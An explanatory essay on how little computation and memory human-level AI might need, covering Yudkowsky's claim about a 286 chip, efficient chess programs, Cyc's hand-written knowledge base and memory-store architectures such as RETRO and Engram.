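A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than a person or a language model, with far less hardware than either. People could build it because they already knew an explicit method for multiplying. If someone found one for thinking in general, human-level AI might run on a tiny fraction of the computing power that brains and trained networks use.

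Eliezer Yudkowsky takes this idea further than almost anyone. In an exchange quoted in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him how much better algorithms could achieve on existing hardware. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level intelligence onto a 286, a chip from 1982. He thought the program could run at human speed, though perhaps with less fine control of movement. He also wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got AGI onto a home computer from 1995, but he didn't know whether it would take a hundred years or a thousand to get close to that.

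John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, similarly wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He thought whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to match people at a task, its programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently.

Neither of them supported this with a calculation, and Byrnes knows of no written justification for Yudkowsky's claim. The closest thing to a justification is an argument in Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), a transcript of a discussion between the two. Yudkowsky points out that brains and computers use energy in such different ways that nobody would predict one's consumption from the other's, and he expects the same to be true of computation. This is a reason to distrust estimates based on the brain, but not to lower them, because an AI design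 unrelated to the brain could also need more computation.

### Arithmetic and emulation

A processor multiplies two numbers in one operation. A language model with 50 billion active parameters performs about 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token. The product of two three-digit numbers has up to six digits, or perhaps two tokens, so the model uses about 200 billion times as many operations as the processor.

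People are bad at arithmetic too, but they can follow a written method. In 2021, Yudkowsky guessed that many people at the 10th percentile of intelligence could learn to multiply six-digit numbers by hand if paid well enough, and that they would easily beat GPT-3 at it. The method takes 36 single-digit multiplications and some additions, and its instructions fit on a sheet of paper.

A language model can use a calculator, but this saves compute only on the multiplication. Suppose a question asks how many seats a school needs for three classes of 28 children, each with two teachers. The model still has to work out that it should add 28 and 2 and then multiply by 3. If it writes ten tokens to call the calculator, they take 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP, and nobody has a one-operation program that could replace them.

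People can save a lot of computation when they know what a machine is doing. Byrnes gives the example of a laptop that simulates a pocket calculator. If the calculator has 5,000 transistors and needs 10,000 clock cycles for a multiplication, the laptop has to update transistors 50 million times, when it could do the multiplication directly in a few cycles.

Byrnes also gives a real example: DICE, a program that simulates every transistor in early video games. In 2011, even the fastest computers couldn't run Pong, a tennis game from 1972, at full speed this way. But anyone who knows the rules of Pong can rewrite it using eight changing numbers, four for the ball's position and speed, two for the bats and two for the scores. At 60 updates a second and perhaps 100 operations per update, this takes 6,000 operations a second, while a PC of 2011 ran at about 3 billion cycles a second. Understanding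 the game therefore cuts the computation by a factor of about 500,000.

If imitating neurons is as wasteful as imitating transistors, a program for human-level intelligence could be very small. But people designed Pong and the calculator, so they started with a full description of what each machine does. Nobody has such a description of the brain, and there may not be one as simple as the rules of Pong.

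### Chess

Chess is a harder test, because nobody knows a quick and exact rule for finding the best move. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through possible continuations. McCarthy says beating a champion this way requires examining about 200 million positions per second. Hans Moravec, in an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, considered Deep Blue equivalent to an ordinary computer performing 3 trillion instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the human brain. McCarthy thought such programs used computation as a substitute for understanding. He expected that people who understood human chess better could write equally strong programs that needed far less computation.

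Chess programs have become much more efficient. In 1995, the program Fritz won the World Computer Chess Championship on a 90-megahertz Pentium. Stockfish 8, a 2016 program with no neural network, could probably have won with about a fiftieth of the computation, or roughly 2 million Pentium cycles per second. A 286 runs at up to about 12.5 million cycles per second, although it does much less in each cycle than a Pentium. Something like Yudkowsky's claim may therefore be nearly true for chess.

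Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in 2018 that playing chess much better than a human takes a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain". Byrnes finds this plausible. He notes that an AlphaZero-style network with fewer than 50 million parameters is probably enough for superhuman chess, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses.

The comparison is less clear for computation than for connections. A network of this kind applies its parameters to each of the 64 squares, so evaluating one position with 50 million parameters takes about 6 billion FLOP. If a bee's synapses carry 0.1 to 1 signals a second, as human synapses seem to, and each signal counts as 1 FLOP, the bee's whole brain performs 0.1 to 1 billion FLOP/s. AlphaZero also evaluates many positions before each move. Conventional programs fit Christiano's remark better. Stockfish 8, running at the Pentium's full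 90 million cycles per second, would have been far stronger than the 1995 champion while using less computation than the lowest estimate for the bee.

Christiano suggested that a mind no more sophisticated than a crow's might likewise beat people at science if someone designed it for that purpose. He thought that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. Chess is only weak evidence for his suggestion, because its rules fit on a page and a program can check exactly whether it has won.

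Chess networks that play without searching offer another way to compare explicit and learned methods. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (DeepMind, 2024) describes one with 270 million parameters, which learned by imitating Stockfish 16's evaluations and looks no further ahead than the next move. The table below combines its ratings from *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) with other programs' ratings from *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 above an opponent scores about three-quarters of the available points.

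| Program | How it chooses a move | Elo rating | Basis of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Hand-written search with a small trained network | 3652 | Games between programs, April 2026 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Large trained network with search | 3444 | Games between programs, April 2026 |
| DeepMind's network | Trained network without search | 2895 | Fast online games against people |
| DeepMind's network | Trained network without search | 2299 | A tournament between programs |
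| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Language model | about 1700 | Outside estimate, 2023 |

The 600-point difference between the two ratings of DeepMind's network shows that ratings from different groups of opponents aren't comparable. Even so, Stockfish, whose search is hand-written, is clearly the strongest. DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that their network doesn't fully match Stockfish and would do badly in tournaments that limit computing power. But Stockfish is no longer a purely explicit program. Since 2020, it has used a small trained network to judge positions because this works better than the hand-written rules.

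A trained network can also use less computation than an older explicit program. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a Leela network with 15 layers, each 1,024 values wide. A standard transformer of this shape has roughly 190 million parameters in its layers and applies them to each of the 64 squares, so choosing a move without search takes about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP. Deep Blue had about three minutes per move, enough time for 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> instructions, which is more than 20,000 times the network's operation count.

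BT4 won all five games against a good amateur rated above 2100. Miłosz and colleagues say such networks play at up to master strength, but avoid the word "grandmaster" because nobody has tested them in slow games. So human-level chess now takes far less computation, as McCarthy predicted, but because of training rather than people understanding the game better. The training also took a lot of computation, since BT4 learned from a huge number of games that another program played using search.

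In 2007, McCarthy called it scandalous that Go programs were so weak. He thought that good players divide the board into regions, analyse each one and then consider how the regions affect each other, and that the programs were weak because nobody had programmed this ability. AlphaGo later beat the best players using trained networks and search, though nobody had programmed it to divide the board. A compact hand-written program that plays Go well may still be possible, but people found the trained one first.

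### Algorithms inside trained networks

People might also find explicit programs by taking trained networks apart. The best-known success is with modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned to do this for a clock with 113 hours instead of 12. It had about 200,000 parameters and was trained on only 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, but it eventually got the others right too.

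The researchers discovered that the network places each number at an angle on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. To add two numbers, a and b, it combines their angles using a standard formula from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here w is 2πk/113, and k is the number of times the 113 numbers go round the circle. For each possible answer c, the network then calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. It does this for several values of k and adds the results, which makes the right answer stand out more clearly.

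This procedure fits into a few lines of code, but people already knew a shorter one, which adds the numbers and subtracts 113 if the result is 113 or more. That takes at most three operations, while the network performs hundreds of thousands. Analyzing the network explained how it worked but didn't produce a better program. The method would be more useful for a skill that people can't yet program.

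Researchers have only partly worked out how chess networks choose their moves. Miłosz and colleagues describe earlier research that found signs of looking ahead in Leela's networks, including information about good moves several turns later. In another experiment, researchers gave a smaller Leela network puzzles with only one winning move. The winning move often emerged in the network's middle layers, but the last layers replaced it with a safer-looking one. By adjusting values inside the network, the researchers made it choose the winning move in most of these cases.

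Solving puzzles is only part of playing chess well, though. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of BT4 on puzzles alone. It improved more at puzzles than any other version they tested, but its playing strength fell by about 260 points. Researchers have studied these networks almost entirely through puzzles, so they know much less about how the networks evaluate quiet positions. Nobody has replaced a strong chess network with a short program extracted from it.

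### Rules and lists

Arithmetic programs are small because one rule replaces a long list of answers. Language and world knowledge contain both rules and lists. The rule that turns "walk" into "walked" works for thousands of English verbs, but a speaker has to learn separately that "go" becomes "went". A program can calculate when the sun rises in any town from the date and the town's position, but it can't calculate the town's name or who founded its museum.

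Most of what people know about English seems to be more like a list than a set of rules. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that grammar accounts for about 700 bits and word meanings for nearly all the rest, so a perfect set of grammar rules would save hardly any space. The meanings may have undiscovered regularities, since words such as "lend" and "borrow" describe the same event from two sides, but nobody has found rules that would replace most of the list. People have also tried to write down general knowledge by hand, and in 2007 McCarthy called the results of one such project, Cyc, "large but spotty".

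Using a long list doesn't have to take much computation, since a computer can find any entry in a sorted list of a billion in about 30 steps. Deciding which entries matter is harder. Someone planning a picnic may need to remember that a guest is allergic to nuts, although nobody has mentioned allergies. A program that checked every fact it knew would do far more work than one that somehow went straight to the right fact.

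A short program can also be extremely slow. A chess program that tries every continuation to the end of the game would fit into a few pages of code and play perfectly, but it wouldn't finish choosing its first move within the age of the universe. Strong programs avoid this by judging positions without playing them out to the end, which takes extra code or trained parameters. To run human-level intelligence on a 286, a program would have to be both short and fast.

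### Memory and speed on a 286

A 286 can address 16 megabytes of memory, or about 134 million bits. Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of 12.5 million bits for English would fit ten times over, but Landauer's estimate of a billion bits for everything a typical adult remembers is about 7.5 times too large. However, a person could forget most of the faces, songs and street names they know and still be just as intelligent, so a program might not need all of that information.

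The program could also keep some of its knowledge on a hard disk. This would hardly help on a typical 286 computer, whose disk held only a few tens of megabytes. Home computers in 1995 often had disks of several hundred megabytes, enough for Landauer's billion bits. The memory objection is therefore much weaker against Yudkowsky's second claim.

Another objection, which Byrnes finds plausible, is that a 286 is too slow to process live video. Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes a billion calculations per second, assuming ten million-point images per second and about 100 computer instructions to detect an edge or a movement at each point. On a 286, adding a number from memory takes 7 clock cycles, so a 12.5-megahertz chip can do fewer than 2 million such additions per second, which makes it at least 500 times too slow.

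Smaller pictures reduce the problem. A grey image of 320 by 240 has 76,800 pixels. A simple filter multiplies and adds nine numbers for each pixel, which takes the chip about 180 cycles per pixel and 1.1 seconds per image, too slow to catch a ball. But if the program processes only one pixel in 16, it can handle about 14 images per second, and once it has found the ball it can skip the rest of the picture. The chip would have little time left for reasoning, but the objection doesn't prove that useful vision is impossible. Human-level intelligence also doesn't require sight, as blind people show.

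Text is a better test of speed. At a speaking pace of four tokens a second, a 286 has about 3 million cycles per token, enough for about 450,000 additions. A model with 50 billion active parameters uses over 200,000 times as many operations per token, and one with 7 billion uses about 30,000 times as many. These gaps are much larger than the factor of 50 that chess programmers achieved in about 20 years. The Pong example shows that savings this large occur, but only when the programmer knows exactly what the machine has to do.

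### Why nobody has proved a minimum size

None of these objections proves Yudkowsky wrong. A proof would have to show that all of the roughly 2<sup>134,000,000</sup> possible programs of up to 16 megabytes fail. It would also need an exact test for human-level intelligence. McCarthy noted that nobody had defined intelligence without referring to human intelligence, so it isn't clear what the program would have to do.

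In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed a mathematical theory of program length. It defines the complexity of something, such as a sequence of digits, as the length of the shortest program that produces it. Writing any program that produces the sequence shows that its complexity is at most the length of that program. Showing that no shorter program exists is much harder, and McCarthy points out that no general method can do it.

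The reason is a kind of paradox. Suppose a program goes through all possible proofs, one after another, until it finds a proof that a particular sequence can't come from any program shorter than a million bits, and then prints that sequence. This program could be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would have printed a sequence that supposedly needs a million. So the search can never succeed unless the proof system allows false conclusions. The same is true for any length well above that of the search program.

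A real 286 has a fixed amount of memory, so in principle somebody could avoid the paradox by running every program that fits and checking what it does, but there are far too many to try.

For random facts, however, counting gives a minimum for the memory a program needs. Allen-Zhu and Li's set of 10 million invented people contains about 516 million bits, so there are roughly 2<sup>516,000,000</sup> equally likely sets of facts. A 286's memory can be in only 2<sup>134,000,000</sup> states. For almost all of those sets, therefore, no program that fits in that memory can answer every question correctly. But this minimum applies only if the program has to know all of those facts. A test of human-level intelligence wouldn't require them, and real facts are often related in ways that a program could exploit.

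*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, an essay on whether very small computers would be safe from advanced AI, suggests that it should be possible to prove that a computer with 512 kilobytes can't use human language fluently. That much memory holds 4.2 million bits, which is a third of Mollica and Piantadosi's central estimate of what a speaker stores about English but five times their lowest. At their central rate of about 310 bits per word, a speaker who knew 10,000 words instead of 40,000 would need only 3.1 million bits, which would fit in 512 kilobytes. So a proof would have to specify how many words a fluent speaker needs and how precisely they must know each one.

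## Hand-built knowledge and separate memory stores

Since 1984, people have spent about 2,000 person-years writing everyday knowledge into a program called Cyc. By a rough count, it contains less than 4 billion bits, which a language model with 2 billion parameters could hold. In newer systems, a network reads from a separate store that training or another program fills. Some of these systems need several times less computation than an ordinary language model, but most need as much storage or more.

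### How Cyc reasons

Douglas Lenat, then a professor at Stanford, started Cyc to write down common knowledge that people rarely state. Lenat (1995) gives examples in *CYC*: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table isn't a table. Readers need this kind of knowledge all the time. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same.

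Lenat thought a program needed such knowledge to learn to read, but couldn't get it without reading. His solution was to write roughly a million statements by hand. He expected Cyc to start learning from text in the mid-1990s, once these statements had given it enough knowledge.

Each statement, or assertion, is a sentence in formal logic. "People love their children" becomes a rule about any x and y: if x is a person and x is the parent of y, then x loves y. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show how Cyc could use this rule to decide whether a parent who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. It needs five more rules:

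- A daughter is one of a person's children.
- Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Somebody who sees an event knows who is doing what.
- People are happy when they learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

To prove that the parent is smiling, Cyc first assumes that the parent isn't. It then combines statements two at a time. From the rules about daughters and about loving one's children, it infers that people love their daughters, so this parent loves this daughter. After about half a dozen more steps, Cyc concludes that the parent is smiling. This contradicts the assumption, so the assumption must be false. The list of steps also explains the answer.

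The answer is only probable, because nearly every rule in Cyc has exceptions. Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against each answer and gives priority to the more specific ones. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in one Spanish town speak Basque, Cyc would conclude that a Spaniard from that town probably speaks Basque. Assertions also belong to contexts, so Cyc can name several Jedi in the Star Wars context and still answer that none exist in the real world.

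Finding the right steps among millions of assertions is the difficult part. A general program for logical proofs can in principle use any of them, but is extremely slow. Lenat noticed that Cyc's general program had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and his team switched it off around 2013. By 2023, Cyc relied instead on over 1,100 specialised programs, including ones for solving quadratic equations and balancing chemical equations.

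Some of these programs use more memory to save time. Cyc could work out whether Austin is in the Milky Way by following a chain of links from the city to the state, the country and so on. One specialised program instead stores every pair of places in such chains in advance. A chain of ten places has 9 direct links but 45 pairs, so the program needs five times as much space to answer in a single step. Hand-written knowledge can therefore be compact, but Cyc has to store much of it several times over to use it quickly.

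### What the work cost and achieved

Stanford Magazine reports that a consortium of American technology companies, including Motorola, Kodak and Hewlett-Packard, paid for Cyc's first ten years. In 1994, Cyc became the product of a separate company, Cycorp, which supported itself through contracts with governments and businesses.

By 1995, the Cyc project had produced a million assertions about 100,000 concepts, with about 100 person-years of work. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu puts the eventual total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is about $7 and 8 minutes of work per rule, if a person-year is 2,000 hours.

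Part of this time went into making each assertion as general as possible. Someone who had written that different horses don't share a leg would try to replace this with the rule that different physical objects don't share parts. They couldn't generalize much further, since different objects can share an owner or a price. Cycorp tried larger teams, but they usually got less done in total, partly because their work was less coherent.

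Cyc found some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors would type a request in ordinary English, and the program was meant to explain why it had chosen each patient. In another project with the clinic, Cyc searched for causal chains that could link a genetic mutation to a disease. A chain might imply, for example, that patients should also have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the patients' records.

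But Cyc never began to learn on its own, as Lenat had hoped it would. In 2023, he and Marcus acknowledged that Cyc often lacked broad or deep enough knowledge, handled language less well than ChatGPT and was often too slow for conversation. Liu concludes that the project failed and that there is no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc.

Cycorp kept the full Cyc system private, so outsiders had little opportunity to test or improve it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this may be why Cyc had so little influence on AI research. The lack of access also makes the project's failure harder to interpret, because nobody outside the company could find out which part was limiting the system.

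### The size of Cyc in bits

Lenat's figures from 1995 allow a rough estimate of how much information Cyc contained. Choosing one of 100,000 concepts takes log<sub>2</sub>(100,000), or 16.6, bits. If a typical assertion combines six concepts, it takes about 100 bits, and a million assertions take 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes. If the later version's vocabulary had grown to a million concepts, each assertion would take about 120 bits, and 30 million assertions would take 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes.

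This estimate relies on a guess about the number of concepts per assertion and leaves out the code of the specialised programs. It is probably too high for the assertions themselves, because a good encoding would use fewer bits for common concepts.

Cyc can also derive far more statements than people entered. Listing which of 10,000 kinds of living thing are different from which others would take about a hundred million entries. Cyc instead stores the biologists' family tree and one rule, which is to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning could produce tens of billions of new conclusions. But these conclusions add no stored information, since the statements people entered already imply them.

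A model with a trillion parameters could hold 2 trillion bits at the usual 2 bits per parameter, about 550 times as much as Cyc. Writing that much by hand would require 17 billion assertions. At Cyc's average rates, this would cost about 110 billion dollars and take about 1.1 million person-years.

Cyc's 3.6 billion bits are over three times Landauer's estimate of what an adult remembers, yet Cyc has nothing like an adult's abilities. Landauer's estimate may be too low, or Cyc may contain the wrong things. Much of what Cyc lacks may also be the ability to tell which of its facts matter in a given situation, rather than factual knowledge. People can't easily write down how to do this, because they mostly don't know how they do it.

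### Sutton's argument against building knowledge in

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his research on how machines learn by trial and error, would have expected Cyc to fail. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then stalls, and a more general method that can use more computation overtakes it. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thought the main reason was that computation keeps getting cheaper, while human knowledge of a problem grows slowly. He recommended search and learning because both continue to improve with more computation.

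Sutton's history is hard to dispute, but it concerns which methods win as computers get faster, not the least computation a task needs. A method can win by making good use of a trillion operations even if some undiscovered program could do the same work with a million. His argument is a reason to doubt that people will find such programs by writing down what they know, but the programs could still exist.

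The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that the winning methods contain human knowledge too. Convolutional networks recognise objects well partly because their designers knew that an edge looks the same anywhere in a picture. This knowledge lets a layer slide one three-by-three detector across a million-pixel picture, which takes nine parameters and nine million multiplications. Connecting each pixel to each of a million outputs would take a trillion of each.

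People also designed attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token with earlier ones. They decided that any token can draw on any earlier one and that the same parameters apply at every position. Training finds the values of the parameters within that design.

Later research partly supports Sutton. In 2020, researchers at Google found that transformers without convolutions did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million. With enough data, a network can apparently learn most of what convolution provides. However, the transformers still had some built-in structure, because they divided every picture into patches and applied the same parameters to each one.

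These successes required people to write far less than Cyc did. Convolution and attention each take a few lines of code, while Cyc took 30 million rules. People seem able to write down a short, general fact about a problem, which can save many orders of magnitude, but writing out a long list of particulars by hand takes too much work. Cyc is therefore good evidence about how much work it takes to write knowledge by hand, but weak evidence about how much space that knowledge must take up.

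### Letting a program fill the store

If writing the knowledge down takes the most work, a program could do it. Lenat and Marcus suggested that language models could translate English into Cyc's logic. They had asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result looked nearly right at first, but it had the date, rather than the person, touching the object. They still thought that correcting such attempts might be easier than having Cyc translate English by itself.

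Other researchers keep the knowledge as ordinary text. In 2021, DeepMind introduced RETRO, a language model that retrieves passages from a database of about 2 trillion tokens. It divides a text into chunks of 64 tokens, finds passages similar to each chunk and uses them to predict what comes next. RETRO has about 7 billion parameters, but it predicted a standard collection of texts about as well as GPT-3, which has 25 times as many.

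In 2023, Tobias Norlund and colleagues found that most of the benefit of retrieval came from words shared by the retrieved passages and the test text. The network therefore copied more, and reasoned less with what it had retrieved, than the original result suggested.

A third kind of store is a table of numbers that the model fills during training. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe one called Engram, developed at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University. It works as follows when a model has just read "Princess of Wales", assuming for simplicity that each word is one token:

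1. **Query.** The program ignores differences such as capital letters, then takes the last two tokens, "of Wales", and the last three, "Princess of Wales".
2. **Lookup.** It converts each of these phrases into eight row numbers with a fixed formula, and reads those rows from the table. There are about 10<sup>15</sup> possible three-token phrases, far too many for each to have its own row, so different phrases sometimes share one. Using eight rows makes it unlikely that two phrases share all of them.
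3. **Comparison.** The network compares what it has retrieved with its current state, which reflects the rest of the text. If the two fit badly, it mostly ignores the retrieved numbers.
4. **Merging.** It adds the rest to its current state, and the following layers continue from there.

The comparison produces a number between 0 and 1:

α = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h is the network's current state, k is a version of the retrieved numbers and d is the number of entries in each. Multiplying h and k entry by entry and adding the results gives a large total when they match well. The function σ turns a large positive total into a value near 1 and a large negative one into a value near 0. Apart from a small step that mixes in results from nearby tokens, the network's new state is h + αv, where v is a second version of the retrieved numbers.

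The program reads the same number of rows however long the table is, so a larger table requires hardly any more computation. It can also identify those rows as soon as it has the tokens. The table can therefore sit in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than the memory on an AI chip, and the computer can send the rows to the chip while the chip works on the first layer. When Cheng and colleagues attached a table of 100 billion parameters to a model with 8 billion, the model ran only 2.8 per cent more slowly. They did not test in this experiment whether such a large table would make the model more knowledgeable.

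### What the table improves

Cheng and colleagues trained four models on the same 262 billion tokens, each using 3.8 billion parameters per token. The first was an ordinary network, and the second was a mixture-of-experts model with many more parameters in total. The third had the same total as the second but replaced some of the experts with an Engram table of 5.7 billion parameters. The fourth had a larger table.

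| Test (scores out of 100) | Ordinary, 4.1 billion parameters | Experts, 26.7 billion | Experts and Engram, 26.7 billion | Larger Engram, 39.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA, facts about people and things | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU, school and university subjects | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
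| MATH, competition mathematics | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

At equal size, a memory table raised the score on reasoning problems by 5 points and the scores on the two tests of plain factual recall by only 1.9 and 0.2, although one would expect it to help most with facts.

Cheng and colleagues explain this by saying that looking up a name frees layers that an ordinary model uses to recognise it. In one earlier experiment, a model needed six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales". Its first layers represented only the country, the next ones a royal title, and the sixth the particular woman. In the Engram model, the fifth layer resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without a lookup table.

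Stored phrases can take over some of the network's computation, but the model still needs enough experts to handle whatever the phrases don't settle. In smaller experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied how they divided the inactive parameters between experts and the table. The model did best when the table got 20 to 25 per cent of them. At 60 per cent, it did only about as well as with no table, and with larger shares it did worse.

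Engram also looks up entries only by their wording. If a question mentions "Prince Charles's first wife" without naming her, it retrieves the rows for those words, and the network itself has to infer that she was Diana.

Memory layers avoid this limitation by searching for entries that match the network's current state. Comparing the state with every entry would be slow, so each entry's key has two halves. With 8,000 first halves and 8,000 second halves, the layer can address 64 million entries but needs only about 16,000 comparisons to find the best matches. In 2025, Vincent-Pierre Berges and colleagues at Meta reported that models with such layers outperformed ordinary models that used more than twice as much computation, especially on factual questions. With their largest memory table, which had 128 billion parameters, a model of 1.3 billion parameters came close to Meta's Llama 2 7B on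 factual questions, although Llama 2 7B took ten times as much computation to train.

### A small core without memorised facts

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, would go further. In 2025, he proposed a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that leaves out most encyclopaedic knowledge in order to be as capable as possible. It wouldn't store the date William the Conqueror's reign ended, for example, but it would recognise the name and could look the date up. Karpathy also suspects that memorised facts hold models back, because models rely on recall when they should reason.

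Even such a core, with 2 billion parameters storing 2 bits each, could hold 4 billion bits, four times Landauer's estimate for an adult. It would lack the breadth that makes chatbots seem more knowledgeable than any person, but it might have room for everything an ordinary person knows.

The proposal depends on how far developers can separate reasoning from knowledge, and there is some evidence that they can. Small models have become much better at reasoning since 2023, but Li found they had gained almost no factual knowledge.

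Cheng and colleagues tested the separation more directly by switching off the Engram table in a trained model. On factual tests, the model kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its original score. On tests of reading comprehension, where the passage contains the necessary facts, it kept 81 to 93 per cent. This suggests that much of the model's factual knowledge depended on the table, but that its ability to use facts given in a passage depended little on it.

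The network in this experiment had learned to work with the table, so removing it suddenly may have done more damage than training without it would have. The sudden change also makes results hard to interpret on mixed tasks, such as reasoning problems, so Cheng and colleagues focused on facts and reading. We therefore don't know how well the network could reason without its table.

Developers can also train a model to look facts up instead of memorising them. In 2025, Linxi Zhao and colleagues at Cornell University trained models of this kind, called limited-memory language models. When such a model needs a fact, it writes a request that names a thing and a relation, such as a person and "birth date". A database returns the answer, and the model continues its sentence. The researchers left these answers out of the error calculation during training, so training did not push the network to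 memorise them. Models with a few hundred million parameters roughly matched much larger ones on factual tests. People can also correct a fact by changing one database entry.

These models show that a database can store many of the specific facts a network needs. It is less clear that a network could reason well about medicine, for example, without storing any medical knowledge itself. Before it can look up whether two drugs are dangerous together, it has to recognize that they might be. General knowledge of this kind affects every step of a person's reasoning, and nobody has clearly separated it from the facts that a model could safely leave out.

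### Savings in parameters and in operations

A separate store can make the network much smaller, but the store then has to hold the knowledge that the network no longer does. The table below compares three of these systems with models that performed about as well, though the model compared with Engram did slightly worse.

| Comparison | Size of the network | Total storage | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
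| RETRO and GPT-3 | 25 times smaller | About 25 times larger | Up to 25 times less per token, before the cost of retrieval |
| Memory layers and Llama 2 7B, on factual questions | 5 times smaller | 18 times larger | 10 times less in training |
| Engram and the model with experts only | Slightly smaller | The same | About a fifth less in training, for predicting long texts |

RETRO's database holds about 9 terabytes of text, while GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Much of the text in the database is repetitive, so a better store could be smaller. The figure for Engram comes from a version that had completed only 82 per cent of its training but predicted long texts about as well as the fully trained model without a table.

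None of these systems reduces total storage, but moving knowledge out of the network can still save money, because ordinary memory is much cheaper than memory on an AI chip. Cyc is more compact, at roughly 450 megabytes by the estimate above, but it does far less. So there is no example yet of a separate store that holds a language model's knowledge in orders of magnitude less space.

The savings in operations are more promising. RETRO's factor of 25 is probably too generous, since better-trained ordinary models of about the same size later outperformed GPT-3 without a database. The tenfold saving from memory layers applies only to factual questions. For general ability, the measured savings are closer to a factor of two or less, compared with models that were already efficient. In Cheng and colleagues' models, for example, experts alone had already cut the parameters used for each token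 to about a seventh of the total.

Cyc may save more compute on the questions it can answer. Lenat and Marcus say that it answers simple common-sense questions almost instantly on a laptop, which performs perhaps 100 billion operations a second. A model with 50 billion active parameters uses that many operations for a single token. But Cyc loses this advantage when a question falls outside its rules, and a person or another program still has to translate the question into logic.

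Looking things up can increase the computation. If Karpathy's core had 2 billion parameters, processing a 1,000-token page to find a date would take about 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP. A model with 50 billion active parameters that has the date stored in its weights could give it in a 20-token sentence with half as much computation. A small core would therefore save the most computation on problems that need a lot of reasoning and few facts, or with a store like Engram's, which supplies a few rows of numbers instead of a page of text.

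## What the comparison implies for the compute AI needs

Estimates of the hardware needed to run human-level AI range from a single gaming PC to several thousand graphics cards. Much of the disagreement is about memory, so it matters whether an AI needs a counterpart for every synapse or only for the information the synapses store. A person's brain performs perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 32 years, while the largest AI training runs of 2025 used several hundred times as much.

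### Running a trained system

The computation a brain performs is enough for human-level thought, so it sets an upper bound on what someone would need if they knew the brain's method and had a chip suited to it. Developers who don't know the method may build something that needs far more computation. The bound is also only as precise as the estimate of the brain's computation, and Carlsmith's range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s spans a factor of 10,000.

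In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimated a 75 per cent chance that a single high-end gaming PC of January 2023, with Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, could run an AI that does science like John von Neumann at human speed. He estimated an 85 per cent chance that a gaming PC of 2033 could run such an AI at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both estimates assume that developers have had about three years to refine the program since the method became widely known.

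The RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, close to Byrnes's ceiling of 10<sup>14</sup> for the brain. It has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough for the 10 gigabytes he originally thought a brain stores. It can read 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could go through all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. Byrnes doubts that thinking requires reading memory that fast. He imagines someone who looks at a painting and recalls a similar drawing from school only when a friend mentions it. If the brain searched its whole memory with every thought, that person wouldn't need the reminder.

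In 2024, Byrnes raised his ceiling to 100 gigabytes but kept his probabilities the same, because he had already allowed for errors of that size. But 100 gigabytes would fill five of these cards. A single PC could keep most of it in slower memory, but that would work only if he is right that a person uses a small part of what they know in any one thought.

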